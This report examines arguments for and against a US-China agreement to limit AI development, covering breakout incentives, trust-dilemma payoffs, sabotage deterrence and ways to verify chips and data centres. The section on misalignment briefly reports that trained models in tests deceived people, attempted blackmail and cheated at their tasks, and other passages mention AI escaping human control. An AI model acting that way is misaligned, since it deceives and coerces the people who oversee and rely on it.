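# Arguments against AI cooperation with China, and the conditional proposals made in reply

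## The dispute over cooperating with China on AI

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and researchers, company heads and officials in both countries have warned that much more capable AI could cause a catastrophe. Some people propose an agreement between the two governments to reduce this danger. Proposals range from talking about the dangers and warning each other of accidents to limiting how far either country develops the technology. Some Americans oppose an agreement because they think the dangers are imaginary. Others take the dangers seriously but expect China to break the agreement or exploit it, and think the United States would be safer staying ahead. The dispute between this second group and people who share its fears but want an agreement is mostly an argument among Americans about China.

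### Who disagrees

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human experts at almost all intellectual work. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark (2025) divided people who worry about AI into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think market competition, weak regulation or China will lead somebody to build it anyway, and they would rather their own company or country did so first. Camp B thinks the race itself is the danger. Tegmark used two public statements to tell the camps apart. In 2023, people from both camps, including the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, signed a sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025, he invited the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies to sign a call to prohibit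 superintelligence, and none did.

Several readers disliked the split into two camps. One said he fitted neither, because he wanted to try hard for global coordination while also preparing for its failure, and he didn't want any relatively responsible developer to stop on its own. The complaint is fair, and some of the people Tegmark would put in Camp A hold a similar view.

The relevant group for China policy is smaller than Camp A. This report calls it the race camp and its members safety-concerned hawks. They think advanced AI could be catastrophic, but also that the United States must stay ahead of China rather than rely on an agreement with it. Cooperation advocates argue for talks, shared safety measures or mutual limits. People who want to race because they dismiss the risks are not part of the race camp, even when they back the same policies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI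 company Anthropic, sharply criticizes them in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He complains that many US policymakers are indifferent to the risks and that some deny AI poses any.

Amodei is one of the three hawks whose arguments matter most in this dispute. Another is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, shortly after OpenAI fired him, according to The Free Press in *Who Should Control AI's Most Dangerous*. In the chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" because the temptation to break it would be too great. The third is Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He ran US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, and before that was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. His *How Trump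 Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before the two presidents met in May 2026, makes most of the case against an agreement in a few pages.

The three fear somewhat different things. McGuire worries first about terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, and then about Chinese cyberattacks. He does not discuss humans losing control of AI systems. Aschenbrenner worries about that loss of control and about a dictator whose obedient AI police and army would make his rule permanent. Amodei lists both of Aschenbrenner's concerns and adds misuse by terrorists.

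This partly explains how a person can fear AI and still want to race. If the worst outcome is a dictator with an AI that obeys him perfectly, then who builds it matters more than almost anything else. The case for racing is weaker for people who most fear an AI that nobody controls, because it hardly matters which country builds it and racing only brings it closer. Aschenbrenner thinks a large American lead helps with both dangers, since the leading country would have time to stop and fix problems.

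In his January essay, Amodei argued that if companies in democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would simply carry on, and he saw no way to make them stop. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown himself, warning that rogue AI agents acting in swarms might seize control of the internet within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, introduced a French translation of the new essay by asking whether Amodei had changed doctrine. He seems to have changed it only partly, since he also wanted to block sales of chip-making equipment to China and crack down on Chinese firms that smuggle chips, as ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reported. President Trump rejected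 the slowdown because he wanted to keep the American lead. Chinese state media denounced it as a ploy to hold China back.

### What there is to limit

An AI company makes a model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well on an enormous quantity of examples. The processing power this takes is called compute, and how much a company has depends on the number and quality of its chips. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. A cap on training would limit how many FLOP a run could use.

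People who design agreements are drawn to compute because it is physical. The chips are expensive, fill large buildings and use a great deal of electricity. Algorithms, the methods a company uses to turn compute into a capable model, are much harder to track. A cap in FLOP does not directly limit improvements in algorithms, which Aschenbrenner credits with at least half of AI progress. He also thinks a person could pass on the essential recipe in a one-hour call.

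Export controls are US rules that restrict, but do not completely ban, the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In November 2026 Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), although they were ordering few. Estimates of how far China trails in computing power depend on whether one measures production or access. McGuire expected China to produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, whereas ChinaTechNews estimated that China has access to one-seventh as much computing power as America. The second figure is presumably so much higher because Chinese companies also use chips they have imported, smuggled or rented in foreign data centres.

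A company short of chips can also improve its models through distillation, in which it trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to copy some of that model's abilities. In September 2026 the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese companies of systematically distilling American companies' models. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation was standard industry practice. All of this bears on the lead, the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. McGuire put the lead at eight months.

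Misalignment is the technical name for an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend. Amodei considers it a real risk that is hard to fix, though it can sound like science fiction to someone new to the field. He argues that engineers don't write a model's behaviour line by line but train it, and he compares training to growing something rather than building it. He also notes that in tests, trained models have deceived people, attempted blackmail and cheated at their tasks. However, he rejects the claim that training inevitably produces machines that seize power.

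Another issue is verification, meaning the inspections, monitoring and technical tools by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Inspectors can count missiles, but a data center looks much the same whether its chips are being used for a forbidden training run or to answer customers' questions, so inspectors would have to do more than count data centers.

### From talks to a halt

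The main events so far are four small steps by the two governments and one essay by a private author:

- In 2024 American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI, and the two countries agreed that a human would always make any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*.
- In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping, meeting in Beijing, agreed to restart the AI dialogue, which had lapsed since 2024.
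- In September 2026 they agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI by November.
- In November 2026 they agreed in Shenzhen, by Bessent's account, that no major military operation should start without a human being involved in the decision.

The Chinese account of Shenzhen is vaguer than the American one. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quoted Xi's appeal for AI to remain under human control but did not mention any military agreement.

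Everything the two governments have agreed belongs at the weak end of what people have proposed. Official talks ask least, since each side describes its worries and nobody has to promise anything. Incident alerts ask a little more: each government would tell the other when something serious went wrong. Some have likened the new channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be bad enough to use it. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI, so the name of the dialogue implies nothing about superintelligence in the stricter sense.)

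Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange gives away some knowledge but leaves both sides free to build what they like. The promises about nuclear and military decisions also restrict how an army uses AI, not how it is developed.

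Caps on training are a different sort of proposal because they would stop companies from doing something they badly want to do. A detailed recent example is *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the earlier AI 2027 scenario. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, by Rodriguez and Cox, describes the plan as a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster rate, and so delay superintelligence until 2040. Each country would regulate its own companies, and every other party could check the result. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. The technology would still advance under the plan, which envisages an economy that roughly doubles every year.

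The most restrictive proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California. They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. Work towards superintelligence would stop until it could go ahead without risk of catastrophe, but people would keep the safe AI applications they already have. Verification is central to the design because the parties do not trust one another. Amodei has called for a slowdown but thinks an outright ban goes too far. He told CBS that a ban would mean giving up medical breakthroughs, according to 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, a Chinese account of the interview.

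These proposals are easy to confuse. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that a deal between Trump and Xi would not be hard and would be "like a one-page document". A pledge to keep AI under human control would fit on one page, but a cap with inspectors would need a much longer document.

The strength of each objection also depends on the proposal, and one that is fatal to a halt may barely apply to an alert system. If China signs up to incident alerts and then hides an accident, the United States is roughly where it would have been with no channel, or slightly worse off if it had come to rely on one. If China signs up to a halt and secretly continues development, it might reach superintelligence while the United States keeps its own work paused. The need for verification varies just as widely. American engineers who receive a Chinese testing method can check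 for themselves whether it works, without an inspector, whereas a training cap that nobody can check depends entirely on trust.

The complaint that China uses negotiations to catch up is different because it applies even to talks. A delegation can spend the whole meeting asking for looser chip rules, and McGuire says something close to this happened in 2024. But a fairly easy remedy is to refuse to discuss chips. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent kept export controls out of the alert system proposal he made in September 2026.

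McGuire accepts a dialogue, provided that it covers only safety and that Washington tightens export controls at the same time. He thinks cooperation will be necessary in the long run. Aschenbrenner would also offer China a deal, once it was clear that America was going to win. The hawks object specifically to limiting AI development now on terms that depend on China's good faith, so defending a hotline does not answer their objection. Nor is a working hotline evidence that a cap on AI development would hold. McGuire thinks the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons was sensible, but says it is no template for anything harder because it did not require China to give up any AI development.

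Against limits of that harder kind the race camp has four arguments. Aschenbrenner makes the first, and McGuire makes the other three. At their strongest they run as follows:

1. If a few months' lead in superintelligence would settle which country dominates the other, each government has an overwhelming reason to break a limit in secret, and to fear that its rival already has, so no limit would survive the period in which it mattered most.
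2. The United States would have no reliable way to check what China was doing, so an agreement would restrain only the country that kept its word.
3. China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States and has a poor record of honouring the commitments it has made, and it would see a limit on AI as one more form of arms control.
4. Beijing's main worry is falling further behind, so it will use safety talks to seek American technology and will use any American restraint to close the gap.

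## The incentive to break an agreement

When a country breaks an arms agreement, the other side can usually respond. If one government secretly builds forbidden missiles, its rival can build more of its own once it finds out. Defection, which means breaking an agreement while the other side keeps it, then harms the other side without defeating it. The race camp's first argument is that AI makes a breakout possible, in which the cheater reaches a decisive capability before the other side can respond.

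### Why a limit might not hold

Aschenbrenner's argument in *Situational Awareness* starts from the claim that superintelligence would decide any war. He thinks a country that had it could put billions of automated scientists to work on weapons and make a century of military progress in less than ten years. He compares this with the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition had no more troops or tanks than Iraq, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence to overcome even nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines, and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles before launch.

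He thinks a lead of a year or two would be enough for this. A few months might be enough if AI systems were improving themselves quickly by then, since AI could go from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time. So a country that secretly kept working for six months during a halt might never face consequences for it.

Aschenbrenner doesn't think fear of AI would stop leaders from breaking a treaty that the same fear led them to sign. He argues that leaders who understand AI well enough to fear it will also understand the consequences of coming second in developing it.

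Arms control has worked before, but Aschenbrenner explains in a footnote why he thinks the precedents don't carry over to AI. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads. Secretly building more would have gained either country little, because both could still destroy each other. An agreement to go down to zero would be much more fragile, because a country that hid ten bombs would be the only one with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks a limit on AI would be similarly fragile. He also cites the naval limits after the First World War as a case where disarming during fast technological change made things less stable.

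The comparison is a good one, but it also suggests that governments could avoid the problem by stopping early. An arms limit is stable when a cheater would need a long time to gain an advantage. That might take only weeks if governments stopped in the middle of an intelligence explosion, but it would take years of secret work if they stopped while AI was still far short of superintelligence. A limit would therefore be less stable the longer governments waited to impose it. Aschenbrenner restricts his own claim in a similar way, saying that arms control would be unstable if the race is tight, "at least in the early phase around superintelligence".

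In his January essay, Amodei gave two reasons for predicting that authoritarian countries would carry on regardless: AI is too valuable to them, economically and militarily, and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a limit. That prediction depends less on a sudden breakout, though he also feared a runaway advantage, in which each generation of AI helps build the next and the leader keeps pulling away.

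However, Amodei described the democracies stopping while China continues, which an agreement with China is meant to prevent. His only objection to a mutual halt was his doubt that anyone could persuade such governments, which is a rather confident prediction. In the same essay he criticises people who think AI will inevitably seize power for relying on tidy stories about incentives, but his own view of China relies on one too. A reader commenting on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's response to the essay, asked how plausible it was that Amodei had just not yet found the evidence that would make China stop.

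Amodei makes an exception for AI-assisted biological weapons, where he sees some chance of global restraint because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. He therefore accepts that a shared fear can sometimes outweigh the incentive to break an agreement, so it matters a great deal whether Chinese leaders fear AI itself in the same way.

### When cheating pays

Some invented numbers make it easier to see how much this fear matters. Take a country deciding whether to keep an agreement that its rival is keeping. Let C be the value to it of mutual compliance, W the value of a breakout that its rival fails to detect, and S the value it gets if the rival catches it. Let p be the chance that the rival detects the cheating in time to stop it. On average, cheating is worth

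(1 − p) × W + p × S

and the country does at least as well by complying if this is no more than C. Rearranged, the condition is

p ≥ (W − C) / (W − S)

Suppose W is 100, C is 60 and S is 0. The threshold is then 40/100, so a 40 percent chance of detection in time is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. Detection after the cheating country has won does not help.

These numbers treat a successful breakout as a pure gain. Now suppose the country's own leaders see a 20 percent chance that the AI they build in secret ends in disaster, and they value the disaster at −200. A breakout is now worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−200), which is 40. That is less than the 60 they get from complying, so they would keep the agreement even if nobody was watching. Smaller fears also help:

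| Chance of disaster, in the leaders' opinion | Value of an undetected breakout | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 40% |
| 5% | 85 | 29% |
| 10% | 70 | 14% |
| 20% | 40 | none |

With these values, the temptation to cheat disappears once the estimated risk reaches about 13 percent. Some Western researchers' estimates are already near or well above that. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it at more than 10 percent within a decade, in a post quoted in the blogger Noah Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026). But these estimates matter only if the people deciding whether to cheat share them, so Smith wants to see China "properly scared".

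The calculation is crude in several ways. Nobody knows what value a government would put on a disaster, and a ruler who expected to lose power anyway might accept a gamble that his country would not. The calculation also treats a government as a single actor, though a company or a ministry might cheat without telling the leadership. The most serious simplification is that the rival in this example always keeps its word.

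### Fear of the other side

A government that does not want to cheat may still do so if it thinks its rival is about to. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, but a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If Washington considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, it goes ahead because 10 percent is the smaller risk, even though it would have preferred that nobody build superintelligence.

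Race advocates tend to see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Both players therefore cheat and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is better described as a trust dilemma, in which each player prefers to comply as long as the other does, and cheats only out of fear that the other will cheat. Both can keep complying if each is confident enough that the other will.

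How confident a country must be that its rival will comply depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman give each country 10 if both comply and 1 if both race. If only one complies, one country gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their printed table appears to reverse these last two numbers, since it gives the 2 to the country that complies, which would leave neither country any reason to cheat. With the numbers swapped to match their text, a country should comply if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. This low threshold is why they can say that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work.

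But in their example, a country that complies while its rival races loses almost nothing, getting 0 instead of the 1 it would have got by racing too. That is hard to reconcile with their own statement that being at a rival's mercy is a worst case for any state. If complying alone is worth −50, the country needs to be about 86 percent sure that its rival will comply before it does so itself. If a race between the two is nearly as bad, at −40, the figure falls to about 56 percent. Much of the dispute between hawks and cooperation advocates is about how these two outcomes compare. Hawks think losing a race would be far worse than running one, while cooperation advocates think running one might be about as bad as losing it.

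The country that is ahead has more to gain from cheating on a halt, though hawks mostly discuss Chinese cheating. If the American lead is eight months, as McGuire estimates, a Chinese company that cheated would need roughly eight months to reach the point where American companies had stopped, and probably longer with so few chips, while an American company that cheated would start from that point. China could shorten the delay by stealing American models, which Aschenbrenner considers easy. Even so, Beijing has at least as much reason as Washington to demand inspections.

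### Whether the winner really wins

All this assumes that a breakout is worth a lot to the country that achieves it, which is true only if superintelligence is decisive and the country stays in control of it.

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that breaking an agreement would give a country a decisive advantage. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that a country can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks to protect them from disabling cyberattacks. Even an ingenious attack on the missiles would probably miss some, perhaps leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation. Amodei worries that AI could locate submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches, but concedes that this may not be feasible and that deterrence may survive. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World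 House and RAND, considers whether advanced AI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. If it would mainly put destructive power into more hands, a country gains less by breaking an agreement, and both governments have more to fear from terrorists than the hawks' argument allows.

The incentive to break an agreement also depends on how quickly military capability improves. Katzke and Futerman note that if it improves gradually, other countries can build their own systems and keep rough parity. Only a sudden leap gives the first country a decisive advantage. Nobody can test in advance whether the improvement will be gradual or sudden. But leaders only have to expect a sudden leap for the breakout argument to hold, because they will act on that expectation.

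In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman mainly explore what follows if the hawks are right that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments are rational and know what is at stake. They argue that a race would then defeat its own purpose.

One reason not to break an agreement is the risk of war. If the United States races ahead and Chinese spies can steal its work, China keeps pace. If they can't, China sees a rival approaching total dominance and has a strong reason to attack while it still can. The United States could avoid this only if China had failed to grasp what superintelligence means, in which case there would be no need to race, or if it could hide a project that uses enormous buildings and power supplies. China might also hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could slow down to be careful. Katzke and Futerman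 cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

A country that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. An AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. A decisive advantage also requires capabilities to rise extremely fast, which leaves researchers little time to find new methods of control when the old ones stop working. Katzke and Futerman argue that the hawks' own assumption makes a loss of control both more likely and worse, though they take no position on how likely it is.

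Finally, a perfectly obedient superintelligence would give whoever ran the project the same advantage over the rest of the country as over foreigners. That could make a coup much easier for a single company, official or part of the security services. A race also requires speed and secrecy, so the public would have little say. Both problems weaken the argument for racing in order to save democracy.

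Aschenbrenner would accept much of this, which is partly why he wants a long lead rather than a close race. But a long lead still leaves a danger of war and may well increase it, because the country behind can see that it will lose. He acknowledges in another footnote that there would be a strong incentive to disable a rival's computing clusters before it was too late.

Katzke and Futerman are less convincing when they move from the dangers of a race to the prospects for an agreement. They show that well-informed, rational governments would prefer mutual restraint, but not that actual governments are well informed. They acknowledge that political will is a bigger obstacle than verification technology. The trust dilemma turns back into a race if even one government thinks it has a good chance of controlling AI, or sees its rival as the greater danger.

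### Deterrence by sabotage

The incentive to attack a rival's data centres could also hold an agreement together, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They predicted that great powers would use cyberattacks, or even missiles, to stop a rival from building superintelligence alone, and called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If they are right, the threat of attack would help enforce an agreement, because a country thinking of breaking out would have to expect its rival to wreck the project, which makes S very low in the model.

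Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, broke the prediction into three claims and estimated how likely each was if the previous ones held. For simplicity, he assumed that the United States was ahead and China was doing the sabotage, though he says the logic works equally well with the roles reversed.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
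|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% | A small lead could grow rapidly once AI does the research | Nuclear weapons may still deter, and officials may dismiss such forecasts |
| China attacks, and delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% | Governments take huge risks to protect their sovereignty | It would fear retaliation, and there is no obvious moment to strike |
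| The United States backs down and does not risk a world war | about 60% | Voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Washington may think China is bluffing, or move the work underground |

Multiplying these figures, which are one researcher's judgement, gives about a 25 percent chance that the threat or use of sabotage slows AI development by at least six months. He expects China to start with cyberattacks and perhaps deniable damage to cables and power lines. He thinks it is less likely to kill researchers, less likely still to fire missiles, and least likely to set off nuclear explosions high above the United States to destroy its electronics. Starting small gives both sides time to negotiate and shows the United States how serious China is.

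A 25 percent chance is a weak basis for a treaty, particularly when failure could mean nuclear war. The threat of sabotage also doesn't remove the need for inspections, since a country can sabotage only a project it knows about. Delaney says verification is crucial to whether a standoff lasts for years or ends in a secret breakout.

Relying on sabotage would also mean leaving AI projects open to attack. Delaney suggests building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see in and a cyberattack would work. Aschenbrenner, however, thinks the United States must lock down its AI companies quickly because China will otherwise steal the lead. The United States could not do both, because the weaker security that allows sabotage would also make theft easier.

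### What Chinese leaders seem to believe

The incentive to break an agreement depends on what leaders think they would gain and what they fear. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how it sees these things, but Chinese officials and companies have made many public statements, and these are mixed.

Chinese AI companies are pressing ahead with advanced AI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*), and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, the process that would drive an intelligence explosion, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies now expect AI to match people but not to far surpass them. Delaney likewise thinks influential people in China are more likely than those in America to doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence.

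This scepticism has opposite effects on the prospects for an agreement. Someone who doesn't expect superintelligence sees little to gain from a breakout, which weakens Aschenbrenner's argument for now. But they also see little danger in continuing to develop AI, so they have no reason to make sacrifices for a halt. If Chinese leaders changed their minds about how capable AI can become, they might become more afraid of it, more tempted by it, or both.

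In a July 2026 speech quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Xi Jinping called in general terms for technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. The article took this to mean that technical AI safety had reached the top of the policy agenda. In September, when warnings from Anthropic researchers about human extinction drew attention in China, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks. Xue Lan (薛澜, 2026), a professor at Tsinghua University, was optimistic about diplomacy in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇*, writing that global AI governance had moved during 2026 from forming a consensus to building institutions.

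Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had different worries. In an essay published in September 2026, he described AI as a threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security because hostile forces could use it to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply. He also discussed cyberattacks, foreign spies and other countries' restrictions on advanced technology, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). China Daily's summary does not mention AI systems escaping human control. In David Cowhig's 2026 translation, Chen calls AI a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers and says China must treat it as a strategic industry. He had made a similar point in April, listing the great-power contest over technology among six categories of threat to the country, according to Trivium China's summary (2026).

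Chen clearly feared AI, but mostly because of what China's enemies would do with it. In the model, this kind of fear does not make a breakout less attractive, and if anything it makes staying behind look worse. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, considers China's pursuit of AI inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. An AI that nobody could control would also threaten the Party, but Chen's essay is weak evidence that the security services see it that way.

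Advocates of cooperation got their best evidence two months later from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with what people expected and could even threaten human survival. American researchers have the same fear of misalignment, and here it appeared in a journal that Party officials read. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The editors did not seem to regret the passage, since they repeated it on the journal's website eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026).

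But the warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan also called for red lines and said AI must stay under human control, but did not call for a slowdown. Qing Yuan criticized export controls, defended each country's right to regulate as it chooses, and asked governments to leave industry room to experiment. Qing Yuan recommended that cooperation start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. jacquesthibs adds that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress.

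Hawks can therefore reply that none of these statements shows any willingness to accept limits. A government can worry sincerely about AI and still decide that the remedy is to build it first and carefully, which is roughly what the hawks recommend for America. Some direct evidence also supports this reading. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that in September Beijing warned about AI and at the same time dismissed American calls to slow down.

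The reply is strong, but that refusal is weaker evidence than it seems. Amodei's call for a slowdown came with demands for tighter controls on sales to China, and Trump rejected it too. Neither government appears to have publicly offered the other a limit that would bind both equally, so neither has had to reject one. jacquesthibs reported that after the Shenzhen meeting in November, Trump said he and Xi agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI, but that phrase is too vague to show what they agreed to.

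Chinese leaders probably do see some chance of disaster, but nobody knows whether they would put it at 2 percent or 20 percent. In the example above, a government that put it at 20 percent would keep its word without inspectors, while one that put it at 2 percent would do so only if it faced at least about a one-in-three chance of being caught. Washington can't tell which estimate is closer to Beijing's, so it would be rash to sign a limit on AI development that relied only on Chinese leaders' fear of disaster.

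## Whether violations could be detected

If Washington can't tell how much Chinese leaders fear AI, it will want to check what they do. But McGuire writes that any agreement "would be impossible to verify". He gives no argument for this, though one is easy to supply.

To be sure that China was complying with a cap on training runs, American inspectors would have to establish that its declared list of data centres was complete, that every chip in them was being used as its owner claimed, and that nobody was getting round the cap with methods that needed fewer chips. A gap in any of these checks could be enough to conceal a violation. Cheating would also be harder to hide in the United States, where a company would have to worry about journalists, lawsuits and disgruntled employees. The Chinese government could order a company to cheat, choose and watch the staff, and close the airspace over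 the building. An agreement with identical terms for both sides might therefore restrain only the United States.

### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

Watching a government delete a trained AI model proves little, because there may be another copy. The model is a file, and one with 70 billion internal numbers, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a cheap portable drive. A missile, by contrast, is a large object with one purpose, and a country that wants more missiles has to build each one.

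Research is hard to observe, so most verification plans start with AI chips. Electricity is the other obvious thing to track, but countries also use it for many other purposes, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND.

The same chips and often the same models serve both civilian and military purposes. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, argue that this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology occupies a narrow niche and needs infrastructure that outsiders can observe. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors could tell them apart only by looking deep into a country's economic and military secrets. This is a serious problem for a ban on military AI, but it matters less for a cap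 on all large training runs, because inspectors would need to know how much computing went into a model but not what it was for.

Finally, a warhead limit means the same thing ten years later, but a limit on FLOP gets looser every year as algorithms improve.

### What inspectors could do without new technology

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how the United States and China could check on each other if either might be a determined, well-funded cheat. They examined three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that safety test results are genuine and come from the right model.

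They concede that the vast majority of the tools they describe need years of research before anyone could use them, but argue that access can often make up for missing technology. Engineers have proposed verifying a chip's location by timing its replies to servers around the world, but an attacker who extracted the chip's secret key could fake those replies. Governments could instead start sending inspectors now to visit the building, count the chips and install cameras to see whether anyone removes them.

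This makes much of the problem political rather than technical. It will not reassure the hawks, who expect China to refuse that kind of access. But China would have to refuse during the negotiations, when the United States could still decline to sign. McGuire's objection is more worrying if China could admit the inspectors and still cheat. How easily it could do that depends on what the inspectors are trying to check.

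### Chips and the factories that make them

New chips would be the easiest to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-making machines. Inspectors could follow each AI chip from the factory through packaging to its data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a factory for frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex for anyone to build in secret. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. However, they don't work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and inspectors would need to enter China's chip factories as well as those of American suppliers.

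Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch AI also identified the buildings that house 15 percent of the total, although it looked only for large sites. Of the chips it could not trace to a company, it attributed 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, but would leave about a million chips worldwide unaccounted for.

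Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) suggests interviewing people in the industry, watching the black market and running sting operations against buyers. Stings are useful against private smugglers but much less so against a secret government project, because the police would be working for the government that is cheating. Foreign intelligence on the black market matters more in that case.

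### Hidden data centres

If China declared only some of its existing chips, someone would have to find the rest. Satellites can find large sites, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power, draw about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. The cooling towers they need are normally found beside far bigger buildings, so they stand out next to one this small. An automated classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample.

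It missed all four of the smaller data centres. The cooling units on a data centre with 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A data centre with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records might help because data centres draw power steadily day and night. But so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories, and Chinese power companies would have to share the records.

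All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders cannot rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. Their figures for ordinary detection are based on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

A government might even put a data centre on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a site of 100,000 H100s drawing up to 200 megawatts and finds that it would be hard to detect once it was running. Currents would usually disperse the heat before it showed at the surface. A listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres, which probably means inside Chinese territorial waters, and even then the site's hum would resemble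 that of a wind farm or a pumping station.

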